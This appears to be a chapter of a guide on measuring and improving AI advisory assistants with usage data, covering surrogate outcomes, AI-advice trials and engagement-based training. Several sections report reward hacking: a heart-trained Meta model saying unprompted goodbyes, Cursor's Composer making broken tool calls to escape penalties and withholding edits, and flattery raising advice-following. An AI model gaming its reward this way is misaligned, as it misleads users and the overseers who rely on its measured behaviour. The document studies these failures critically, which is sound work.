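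The experts in the workshop agreed that short-term and long-term effects are usually in the same direction. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. This helps in deciding how long to run a test, but the long-term outcomes were business ones such as activity and revenue. These results show that early usage predicts later usage, and provide little evidence about whether anyone benefited.

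The exceptions are more relevant to an adviser, because several involved the quality of the content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking rules that limit clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. These users were more active on most measures after one month, but less active after two years. When Bing deliberately worsened its search results, people first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually came back less often. So when a change affects quality, short-run usage can mislead even a company that cares only about long-run usage.

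### The surrogate index

A team that hasn't run many long experiments can combine a short experiment that records usage but not outcomes with older records that contain both, such as last season's phone survey. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use the two together to estimate the experiment's effect on outcomes, and when that estimate is correct.

Let W be the version a user gets, S the short-term signals, X the user's background before the experiment, and Y the outcome. The surrogate index is the average outcome in the older records among people with a given background and given signals:

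index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The team then calculates the index for every user in the experiment and compares the versions:

estimated effect on Y = average index on the new version − average index on the old version

In the simplest case, where each signal adds a fixed amount to the predicted outcome, this means multiplying the experiment's effect on each signal by that signal's weight in the older records, then adding up the results.

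The estimate equals the true effect under three assumptions, including unconfoundedness and comparability. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, the version they get is unrelated to how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment guarantees this. Comparability means that signals predict outcomes in the same way in the older records as in the experiment. This may not hold if the older records come from maize farmers and the new version goes to coffee growers.

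Surrogacy is the hardest condition to satisfy. It comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who proposed in 1989 that a valid surrogate makes the outcome independent of the treatment. Once you know someone's S and X, also knowing their W doesn't help you predict their Y. Any effect the new version has on the outcome must therefore show up in the signals.

In the older records, among farmers whose success depended on money, 67 per cent of those who returned solved their problem, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not return. If a new version raises the return rate from 60 to 66 per cent, the index predicts a gain of 0.06 × 17, or about one percentage point. That would be 200 extra problems solved among 20,000 farmers, but none of the gain would be real, because returning made no difference. If the team had recorded income and included it in X, the index would correctly have predicted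 no gain.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had run as a randomised experiment at four sites. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from Riverside's first six quarters of data and the records of the other three sites. The predicted effect on employment was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller.

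This result is encouraging, but the short-term signals were mainly early employment and earnings, which are early versions of the outcome, whereas return visits to a chatbot are not an early version of crop health. A pest service would do better to ask farmers after a week whether they had found the right product and whether the damage had stopped spreading. Sigerson and colleagues likewise report that the short-run version of the target measure is often hard to beat.

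Early outcomes can still be insufficient on their own. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing whom to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Targeting based on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing practice. After the first month, the surrogate index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from the true 18-month results.

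### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate.

Suppose that returning to the pest service raises a farmer's chance of solving the problem by ten percentage points, because farmers can correct mistakes on a second visit. Suppose also that the friendlier style brings more farmers back, but its vaguer dosage instructions lower everyone's chance by five percentage points.

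| | Old style | Friendlier style |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who return | 60% | 70% |
| Problems resolved among those who return | 64% | 59% |
| Problems resolved among those who do not | 54% | 49% |
| Problems resolved overall | 60% | 56% |

An index built from records of the old style would predict 61 per cent (0.7 × 64 + 0.3 × 54) for the friendlier version. The true figure is 56 per cent, so the team would expect a gain of one point and get a loss of four. Prentice's condition fails because the version affects the outcome even among farmers who returned.

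The team could reduce the error by adding a signal for whether the reply stated a dose. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. In their example, clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases well when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

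No statistical test can reveal from the two datasets alone whether a version affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the signals, because neither dataset contains the version, the signals and the outcome for the same person. The team has to follow some experiments through to the outcome. Even then, the result may not hold for long, because surrogates can stop predicting the outcome when circumstances change or when a team starts optimising for them. In advanced colorectal cancer, the effect on progression-free survival explained 98 per cent of the variation in the effect on overall survival across ten early trials, but only 46 per cent in a later analysis of 22 trials, by which time patients had more follow-on treatments available.

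### The AI Security Institute's advice trial

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute began a trial that compared talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem with talking to it about hobbies. Unusually, the trial measured activity in the chat, action afterwards and well-being in the same people. The personal-advice conversations came in eight versions, which varied whether the instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model had personal details such as the user's age and questionnaire answers. About 95 per cent of participants completed the follow-up.

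In the advice group, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed hobbies. The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one scale. At follow-up, the difference between the groups on this scale was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The advice group was also no more likely to say that following the advice had made them feel better. Around 6 to 8 per cent of people in every condition developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold.

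The trial cannot settle whether advice-following is worthless as a surrogate. In the advice group, the change in well-being was 0.11 higher among people who followed the advice than among those who did not. Even if following the advice caused all of that gap, 16 extra followers per 100 people would raise the average by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02, which is within the interval. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a very small one.

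The effect of personal details fits less well with using advice-following as a surrogate. Compared with versions that lacked these details, giving them to the model raised advice-following from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent and improved well-being at follow-up by 0.05. By the same arithmetic, four more people per 100 following the advice would account for less than 0.01 of that improvement, so the details probably helped in another way. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details offset some of the discomfort of discussing a problem, since even the people whose model had them did no better than those who had talked about hobbies.

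Neither activity in the chat nor an overall sycophancy score was clearly linked to whether people later followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis, however, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. If that relationship is causal, a team could raise advice-following just by making the chatbot flatter people. People also did not become much more selective when the stakes were high, and 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very severe still said they had followed the advice.

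Participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. The control group talked to the same chatbot, so the trial compares two kinds of conversation and cannot show how either compares with asking a friend or doing nothing.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had information from a survey, and one had neither. Repeated exposure changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did.

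If ratings shift as people get used to a chatbot, a team that compares ratings before and after a launch may credit a new feature with a change that would have happened without it. A team can avoid this error by keeping a comparison group on the old version over the same period. The trial measured attitudes, disclosure and reliance, but not whether anyone's relationships improved. The researchers also paid people to complete all five days, so coming back doesn't show that they valued the advice.

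### Trials in business and health

Small businesses are a good setting for testing advice because money is easier to compare between people than well-being. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs that gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on GPT-4. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, could not rule out that the average effect on revenue and profit was zero.

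Within that average, owners whose businesses were already doing well did just over 15 per cent better with the assistant, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Otis and colleagues traced the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out, rather than to the questions they asked or the advice they received. A team reading the conversations would therefore have had little chance of telling which owners were doing worse with the assistant. It would have needed the owners' accounts, grouped by how well each business was doing at the start.

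In medicine, the gap can appear before anyone acts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

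When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. People with a chatbot identified the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, no better than the control group.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 per cent of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 65.7 per cent of the time in conversation with a person. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestions from those the models offered. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct,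 compared with 39 per cent of those on users' final lists.

The participants were imagining symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions. But a team cannot establish that by testing the model alone or with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues used a language model to play the patient, the scores were higher than those of real people and only weakly related to them.

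Users with some training may get more from the same kind of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked through cases, half of them with a language model. Students with the model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for students without it. This gain was in accuracy on test cases, not in patients' health.

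### Better care, similar recovery: the Penda Health trial

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with three-year diplomas treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool checks their notes during the visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool from April to July 2025, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

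Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated officers with the tool more highly. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. The tool also improved the notes the experts used, so part of the gain may reflect better record-keeping. Measures such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment of high blood pressure did not detectably differ.

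Treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated 23 per cent lower odds of failure with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool may have a modest benefit, but the trial did not demonstrate one. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made any difference harder to detect.

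Satisfaction would have been a poor surrogate here, even for the quality of care. Among the 826 patients surveyed, the median satisfaction score was 4 in both groups, although experts saw a clear improvement in diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool.

Some of the tool's potential benefit may have been lost because the officers often did not follow its advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated about 92 per cent as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of those cases and partly in 57.3 per cent, and the experts judged 71.6 per cent of the officers' decisions about the advice to be unjustified.

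An earlier study of around 40,000 visits in the same network had more favourable results. Agweyu and colleagues report that an almost identical tool reduced diagnostic and treatment errors by improving documentation and adherence to clinical standards. Reducing errors improves care and is a reasonable intermediate target for a medical adviser, but the randomised trial was too small to show whether it helps more patients recover.

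### Simulating results that take decades

The results of some advice appear too late for any trial to measure. A 25-year-old who asks how to invest will not know how well the advice worked until retirement, when the model that gave it will be long out of date. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimated the lifetime results by simulation.

They first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. Using real people's messages partly avoids the problem Bean and colleagues found with simulated patients, because the messages omit what people would normally leave out. Only 34 per cent of the financial descriptions mentioned any dollar amounts.

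The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who start work at 22 with no savings. For each simulated year, the program takes a message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own, and sends it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converts the written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The program then draws that year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, based on US data, and repeats the process until the person dies or reaches 90.

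In one example, a 26-year-old has $62,223 of income after tax and $24,380 in savings. Following the advice means spending $44,378 and saving $17,845, with $5,400 going into bonds and cash-like savings and $12,445 into diversified stock funds. After a pay rise and a year of investment returns, the person turns 27 with about $43,300 in savings and asks for advice again.

Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with respondents' actual behaviour, the best possible choices in a standard economic model, and advice given in response to a detailed message written by researchers. Following GPT-5.2's advice would give almost everyone savings above $10,000 by age 30 and move most people closer to the economic model's best choices. But under its advice, people who had lost their jobs would cut spending too sharply, even when they had enough savings, and retired people would spend too little.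 The detailed message reduced these faults. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

Small differences in advice add up over a lifetime. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports a shortfall of almost $100,000, or 6 per cent, at age 60 when the messages come from people who had not used AI for financial advice before. Satisfaction ratings could not reveal this, because each year's advice would look sensible to the person who received it.

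An advisory service could use the same method to compare two versions of its assistant. If the version with more return visits left simulated users with less money at 60, the team would have a warning before any real user had followed the advice for long. The simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about the economy and what counts as a good financial life, and it leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and managing debt.

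It also assumes that people follow the advice in full every year. FarmerChat's users did something resembling the advice about a third of the time, and the Kenyan business owners got opposite results from similar suggestions. To predict results for its own users, a service would have to measure how much of the advice they carry out and use those figures in the simulation instead.

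## Changing the assistant with usage data

Once a team has read its usage data and tested it against outcomes, it has to decide how to change the assistant. There are five main ways to do this, and they differ in how strongly they optimise the assistant for a high score on the measure. Reading fifty complaints and rewriting one instruction involves very little optimisation, while a training run that scores millions of answers by their predicted rating involves a great deal.

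The routes also change different parts of the system. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes three parts: the model, the "harness" (the code, instructions and tools that every user gets), and extra context kept outside the harness. Changes to the harness and context are usually easy to inspect and undo, while a training run alters millions of parameters that nobody can read.

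| Route | What changes | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read logs and edit | Instructions, source documents | Someone can name the fault |
| A/B test | Which version users get | Experts accept every version on offer |
| Training on logged chats | The model, through chosen examples | Instructions cannot convey the skill |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted behaviour | The model, through a score | The behaviour is close to the outcome |
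| Memory | What the assistant knows about one person | Personal facts change the right answer |

### Editing by hand

Version B of the invented pest service named the pesticide but left out the dose. Adding one line to the assistant's instructions would probably fix that. Edits like this are the best first step for most advisory services, because an agronomist can check the change before any farmer sees it. If the problem is in the source material, staff can add or correct a document instead.

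The main risk is that an edit fixes one answer but spoils others. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) addresses this with tests that can be rerun later. In its example, a developer records the runs of an AI financial analyst working on made-up company data, adds comments from people and from a language model, and turns the comments into tests. Software then ranks possible changes to the harness, and a coding agent makes them. The pest service could test before each release whether every treatment answer states a dose.

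These tests are only as good as the comments they are based on. If users mostly complain that answers are too long, the tests will enforce short answers, even when a farmer needs a safety warning. Someone who knows the subject should approve each test.

Large services have too many logs for people to read. ZenML describes how Replit, whose agent builds software for its users, groups similar logs into issues for engineers to investigate. The size of a group shows how often a fault occurs but not how serious it is, so a few cases of the assistant giving the wrong dose for a dangerous pesticide deserve attention before thousands of complaints about formatting.

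### Picking a winner

An A/B test is a good way to choose between versions that have already passed expert review. The choice depends on what the team measures, and a measure's name can be misleading.

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that companies use to answer their customers' questions. According to OpenAI, Intercom tries new models on transcripts of real support conversations, then runs live tests that compare resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Using this process, it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 within days.

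Intercom counts two kinds of "resolution". A resolution is confirmed when the customer says the answer helped, and assumed when the customer leaves without giving feedback or being passed to a human. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, so a customer who gives up without saying so raises both the success rate and the revenue. An advisory service that uses such a measure should report the two kinds separately and phone some of the people who left without giving feedback.

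Activity measures are similarly ambiguous. ZenML notes that if Replit's agent runs longer after a change, it may have done more useful work or got stuck in a loop. Replit also checks whether users ship something, which is much closer to their goal.

Testing many versions at once makes it more likely that the winner scored well by chance. Suppose the pest service tries 20 wordings of its instructions on 1,000 farmers each, and the true return rate is 60 per cent for all of them. The best-scoring wording would still, on average, come out about 2.9 percentage points above the mean. The team should test the winner again on different farmers before believing the gain.

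### Turning logged chats into training examples

Some skills are hard to write down as instructions, such as knowing what to ask when a farmer's whole message is "Coffee spraying". A team can instead use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies by adjusting its parameters to make those replies more likely.

Logged replies are not always good enough to copy. CharacterFlywheel, the system behind Meta's AI characters, takes conversations from the logs but generates new replies to them, a method called rejection sampling. As Nie and colleagues describe it, a suitable model writes several replies, y₁ to yₖ, to a logged conversation x. A reward model gives each one a score, r(x, y). The best reply becomes a training example only if its score reaches a set threshold:

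keep y* = the reply with the highest r(x, y), if r(x, y*) ≥ τ

Optimisation pressure increases with the number of replies the reward model scores. The highest-scoring of two replies will usually be ordinary, while the highest-scoring of a hundred may be an odd one that the reward model happens to overrate. A small advisory service could have an agronomist choose the replies instead, which is slower, but the agronomist knows whether the dose is right.

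The team also has to choose which conversations to include, because heavy users and popular topics dominate raw logs. Meta removes near-duplicates, limits any one character to 3 per cent of the sample and ensures that opening messages make up at least 10 per cent. A farming service could similarly limit the share of the sample that comes from any one farmer or crop.

### Training on hearts

Reinforcement learning can use predicted user behaviour directly as the score. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this is attractive because paid raters may not want what users want. Han and colleagues tried this on Meta AI and called the method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF).

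Hearts were linked with retention, plentiful enough to train on, and clearly positive. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

To train the reward model that predicts hearts, they raised the share of replies with a heart to a tenth, about a hundred times the share in real use. Without this adjustment, a model could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by never predicting a heart. The reward model reads up to ten turns of conversation and gives a probability, p, that the latest reply will receive a heart. Training reduces this quantity:

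loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 otherwise. The loss is largest when the model assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome.

Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same question, but a heart reaction applies to only one. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers and removed one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the better answer. The format of user reactions is therefore a minor problem compared with what they measure.

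The researchers then combined the hearts reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on experts' judgments. They trained three versions of the assistant from the same starting model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each training question, the assistant wrote four answers, a reward model selected the best, and training made that kind of answer more likely. A penalty discouraged large changes from the starting model. Training ran for about 10,000 rounds of 128 questions, or roughly five million scored answers.

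Finally, Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to the three versions and counted hearts over at least a million messages for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

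Out of a million messages, about 1,000 received a heart on the baseline, 1,097 on the middle version and 1,280 on the strongest. The 95 per cent interval for the middle version's gain runs from under 1 per cent to about 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The strongest version's gain, between 19 and 37 per cent, is much less likely to be due to chance.

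Helpfulness fell by about 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, but the reward-model formula from the first section roughly converts score gaps into preference rates. A gap of 0.07 means a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 52 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56 per cent. The loss is modest on this scale, but a rater who cannot check the facts could miss a larger one.

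The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Relationship support is also advice, so people were rewarding a warmer tone in conversations where the substance matters.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where people often left a heart as they ended a chat. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered every message with a goodbye. This is reward hacking, because saying goodbye raises the predicted chance of a heart without helping anyone.

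Han and colleagues saw no such repetition in the middle version and thought it struck a healthy balance. That balance may suit casual chat, but it is doubtful for an adviser. The middle version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, which an adviser needs to ask when a farmer's problem is unclear.

The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. In the experiment, each reward model had its own set of questions, so the helpfulness model did not score the answers chosen for hearts. The proposed rule should block a pointless farewell, but it would be less effective against a friendly answer with the wrong dose, unless the raters who trained the helpfulness model knew the right one. It would be safer to use the heart model as one check before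 release, alongside checks on accuracy and safety, as Han and colleagues also recommend.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

CharacterFlywheel combines several ways of changing a model with usage data in a repeated cycle. Meta releases a model, collects conversations and ratings, trains new reward models, and uses them to build examples and train the next model. Staff compare the candidates on fixed tests, then try the best one on a random group of users. If it does well, it becomes the next release. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024.

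The main reward comes from paid raters' choices between replies. Meta uses its predictions of whether users will keep chatting or give a thumbs-up only to help rank replies for rejection sampling, because users' reactions are too biased to optimise for directly.

The goal is engagement, which Meta measures as breadth and depth during a seven-day A/B test. With n as the number of people assigned to a version, the formula for breadth is:

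breadth = (1 / n) × Σ (periods active / periods in the test)

If the periods are days, someone active on three days out of seven adds 3/7 to the sum. Depth leaves out people who never used the product:

depth = total use / number of users with any use

Seven of the eight versions tested after launch improved on the existing one. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, from different versions. Some of the growth came from new features. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7 per cent. The next version, which could add images without being asked and included other changes, raised it by a further 2.1 per cent.

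Version 12 failed with real users, as breadth barely changed (+0.05 per cent) and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Before release, Meta had calculated its win rate, the share of conversations in which a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's. On conversations from users, the win rate was 70.7 per cent, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably.

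In a second warning, version 12 had won only 43.7 per cent of the time against its predecessor on conversations from Meta's internal testers. It also used far more emojis. The team decided to keep win rates below 65 per cent, ideally at 60 per cent, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning sign. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

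The 65 per cent limit is based on one failure in one product, so another service should not copy the number. Comparing two reward models trained on different data is more widely useful, since they are less likely to share faults. Neither precaution protects users from a version that really is more engaging but is bad for them.

Removing a bias from the reward model may not remove it from the assistant. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations. The team now also cleans the training conversations.

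Many of the replies did get better. Unnecessary refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20 per cent to under 5 per cent, and violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between versions 2 and 8. But the model got worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5 per cent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0 per cent for the general-purpose Llama model used as a baseline, and it lost about 19 points on one programming test. Meta can accept these losses in a character built for conversation, but an adviser has to calculate dilutions and loan repayments correctly.

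Nie and colleagues say the product supports entertainment, social connections and well-being. They report engagement and the quality of replies, but no outcomes in users' lives. Depth of engagement was 18.2 per cent higher among people who used version 11 than among those who used the previous version, but that figure doesn't show whether the change made users lonelier or less lonely.

### Predicting an experiment before running it

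Each of those A/B tests ran for a week on a share of Meta's users, which limits how many versions a team can try. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict the result of an experiment on a Meta assistant before any user sees the new version.

The first component is a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. The second is a fixed test set of 4,832 cases. Each candidate version answers all of them, the classifier scores the answers, and the team compares the candidate's average score with the current version's.

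That difference is not yet a prediction of the experiment's result, because a return within six hours is not the same thing as engagement over seven days. The third component, calibration, uses past experiments to convert one into the other:

predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

One of the four z terms is the difference in classifier scores. The other three describe the versions, including whether the candidate's underlying model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The weights, β, come from earlier experiments, and d adjusts for how long the experiment runs. To measure uncertainty, the researchers repeat the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the cases. If the interval includes zero, they treat the result as inconclusive.

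Li and colleagues fixed the formula before applying it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The A/B tests showed a statistically significant change in engagement in 68 of these comparisons. Of the method's 75 calls, 58 were correct.

Precision is the share of calls that were correct: 58 / 75, or 77.3 per cent. Recall is the share of significant changes that the method caught: 58 / 68, or 85.3 per cent. A method can score well on one by neglecting the other, for instance by making a single safe call or by calling everything. F1 combines them so that both have to be high:

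F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 81.1 per cent

The uncalibrated classifier score had an F1 of 34.3 per cent and got the direction wrong 31 times, while the calibrated method never did.

Most of this improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers, where the raw score nearly always favoured the wrong model and the term for capability corrected it. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, F1 was 66.7 per cent with calibration and 63.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. This weakens the case for using the method in practice, because Meta uses it to choose between training checkpoints and between sets of instructions, and these comparisons are mostly within a tier. The method still did better than five other evaluators in use at the company, with an F1 of 72.4 per cent on a shared set of comparisons against 46.7 per cent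 for the best of the others.

Li and colleagues write, "The optimization target is not user welfare." They point out that the six-hour label does not distinguish people who return because the assistant helped from people who return because it did not. The method could also discard a version that helps a small language group, since the researchers did not check results by group. They recommend using the method to choose which versions to test and having people decide whether to launch them.

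Even used this way, it adds pressure towards engagement. A team that could test five versions a month can now screen a hundred, and every version that reaches users will have been selected for predicted engagement. The same design could in principle predict real-world outcomes, using follow-up calls to farmers instead of six-hour returns. But Li and colleagues developed the calibration on 552 comparisons from 19 experiments, and few advisory services have measured outcomes for even five experiments.

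### Training on live responses

Meta's team also found that recent data works better. A copy of a model trained on conversations from the latest release had 10.6 per cent more engagement depth than a copy trained on conversations from earlier releases. Some companies have shortened the cycle until training is nearly continuous.

The clearest accounts come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is at least 25 per cent. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

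0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so the reward favours making no suggestion when one would probably be a nuisance. Cursor collected new data and released an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. The model it announced in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions. A count of total use would not have shown this improvement.

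Acceptance can still be a poor target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions in Copilot, its coding tool. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. Training also led an early version to pad its suggestions with unnecessary comments, so GitHub added a penalty for those.

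In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it before release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle takes about five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

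Composer also exploited the reward in two ways. One involved tool calls, the instructions the model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an incorrectly formed call, so the model avoided the penalty for failing a hard task if it made a broken call. The model learned to do this, and Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other exploit, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid losing points by not writing code. The share of replies containing an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

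Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect, halving the number of follow-up questions. In both cases, a quirk of the reward changed how many questions the assistant asked, largely regardless of how many the user needed. An advisory service should have experts judge a sample of unclear requests, and check whether the assistant asks a follow-up question when it should and answers when it can.

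Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. This argument has some merit in programming, where people can run the code and usually respond within an hour. Even so, staff caught the excess questions by watching the rate of edits. Users have much less evidence for judging advice. A farmer may need four weeks to learn whether a treatment worked. In that time, a five-hour cycle could produce 134 new versions, all trained on reactions to advice that nobody had yet seen succeed or fail.

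*Position* (2026) makes the general case for continuous training, which is that a system that largely ignores the feedback it receives after release will keep performing below its potential. This is persuasive when the feedback measures success, but when it measures approval, continuous training mainly gets people to approve of the assistant sooner.

A sensible safeguard is to check the reward before each round of training. *G-CAST* (2026), a system for training online shopping agents, replays selected customer requests several times and checks for signs that the reward has become unreliable. If it finds any, it repairs the reward and tests it on a separate batch before training continues. It also sets some requests aside to check whether the agent's abilities are getting worse. A pest service could do something similar with cases where the crop's outcome is known, pausing training whenever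 the reward favours advice that failed.

### Remembering each person

Memory changes the answers one person gets without changing the model. The software saves information from earlier conversations and adds it to later ones. Memory is difficult to rank against the other routes because the pressure towards engagement depends on what the software saves.

Using facts about the user's situation can make a system's advice much better without optimising it strongly for any measure. If a pest advice system stores the fact that a farmer grows coffee on half a hectare, the farmer does not have to enter it again. Using personal details also slightly improved well-being in the AI Security Institute's trial.

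Saved preferences are riskier because software that records which replies a farmer rated highly and imitates them is tuning the adviser to one person's approval, with very few ratings and no comparison group. A farmer who dislikes blunt warnings about a banned pesticide may stop getting them, while other farmers still do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) warn in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on users' feedback creates an incentive to manipulate or deceive the people most susceptible to it. A detailed memory could make those people easier to identify.

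A reasonable rule is to save facts that would change an expert's advice, let users see and correct them, and let preferences affect only things like language and length. The maize farmer who could not afford to spray for armyworm would then need to explain this only once, and the next recommendation could start with treatments she can afford.

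## Why a usage measure fails once it is optimised

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but a precaution against one may not protect against another.

### Regressional: the best of 20 versions

Any imperfect proxy reflects things other than the goal, so selecting for a high score also selects for those things. This is called regressional Goodhart, and no choice of measure avoids it completely.

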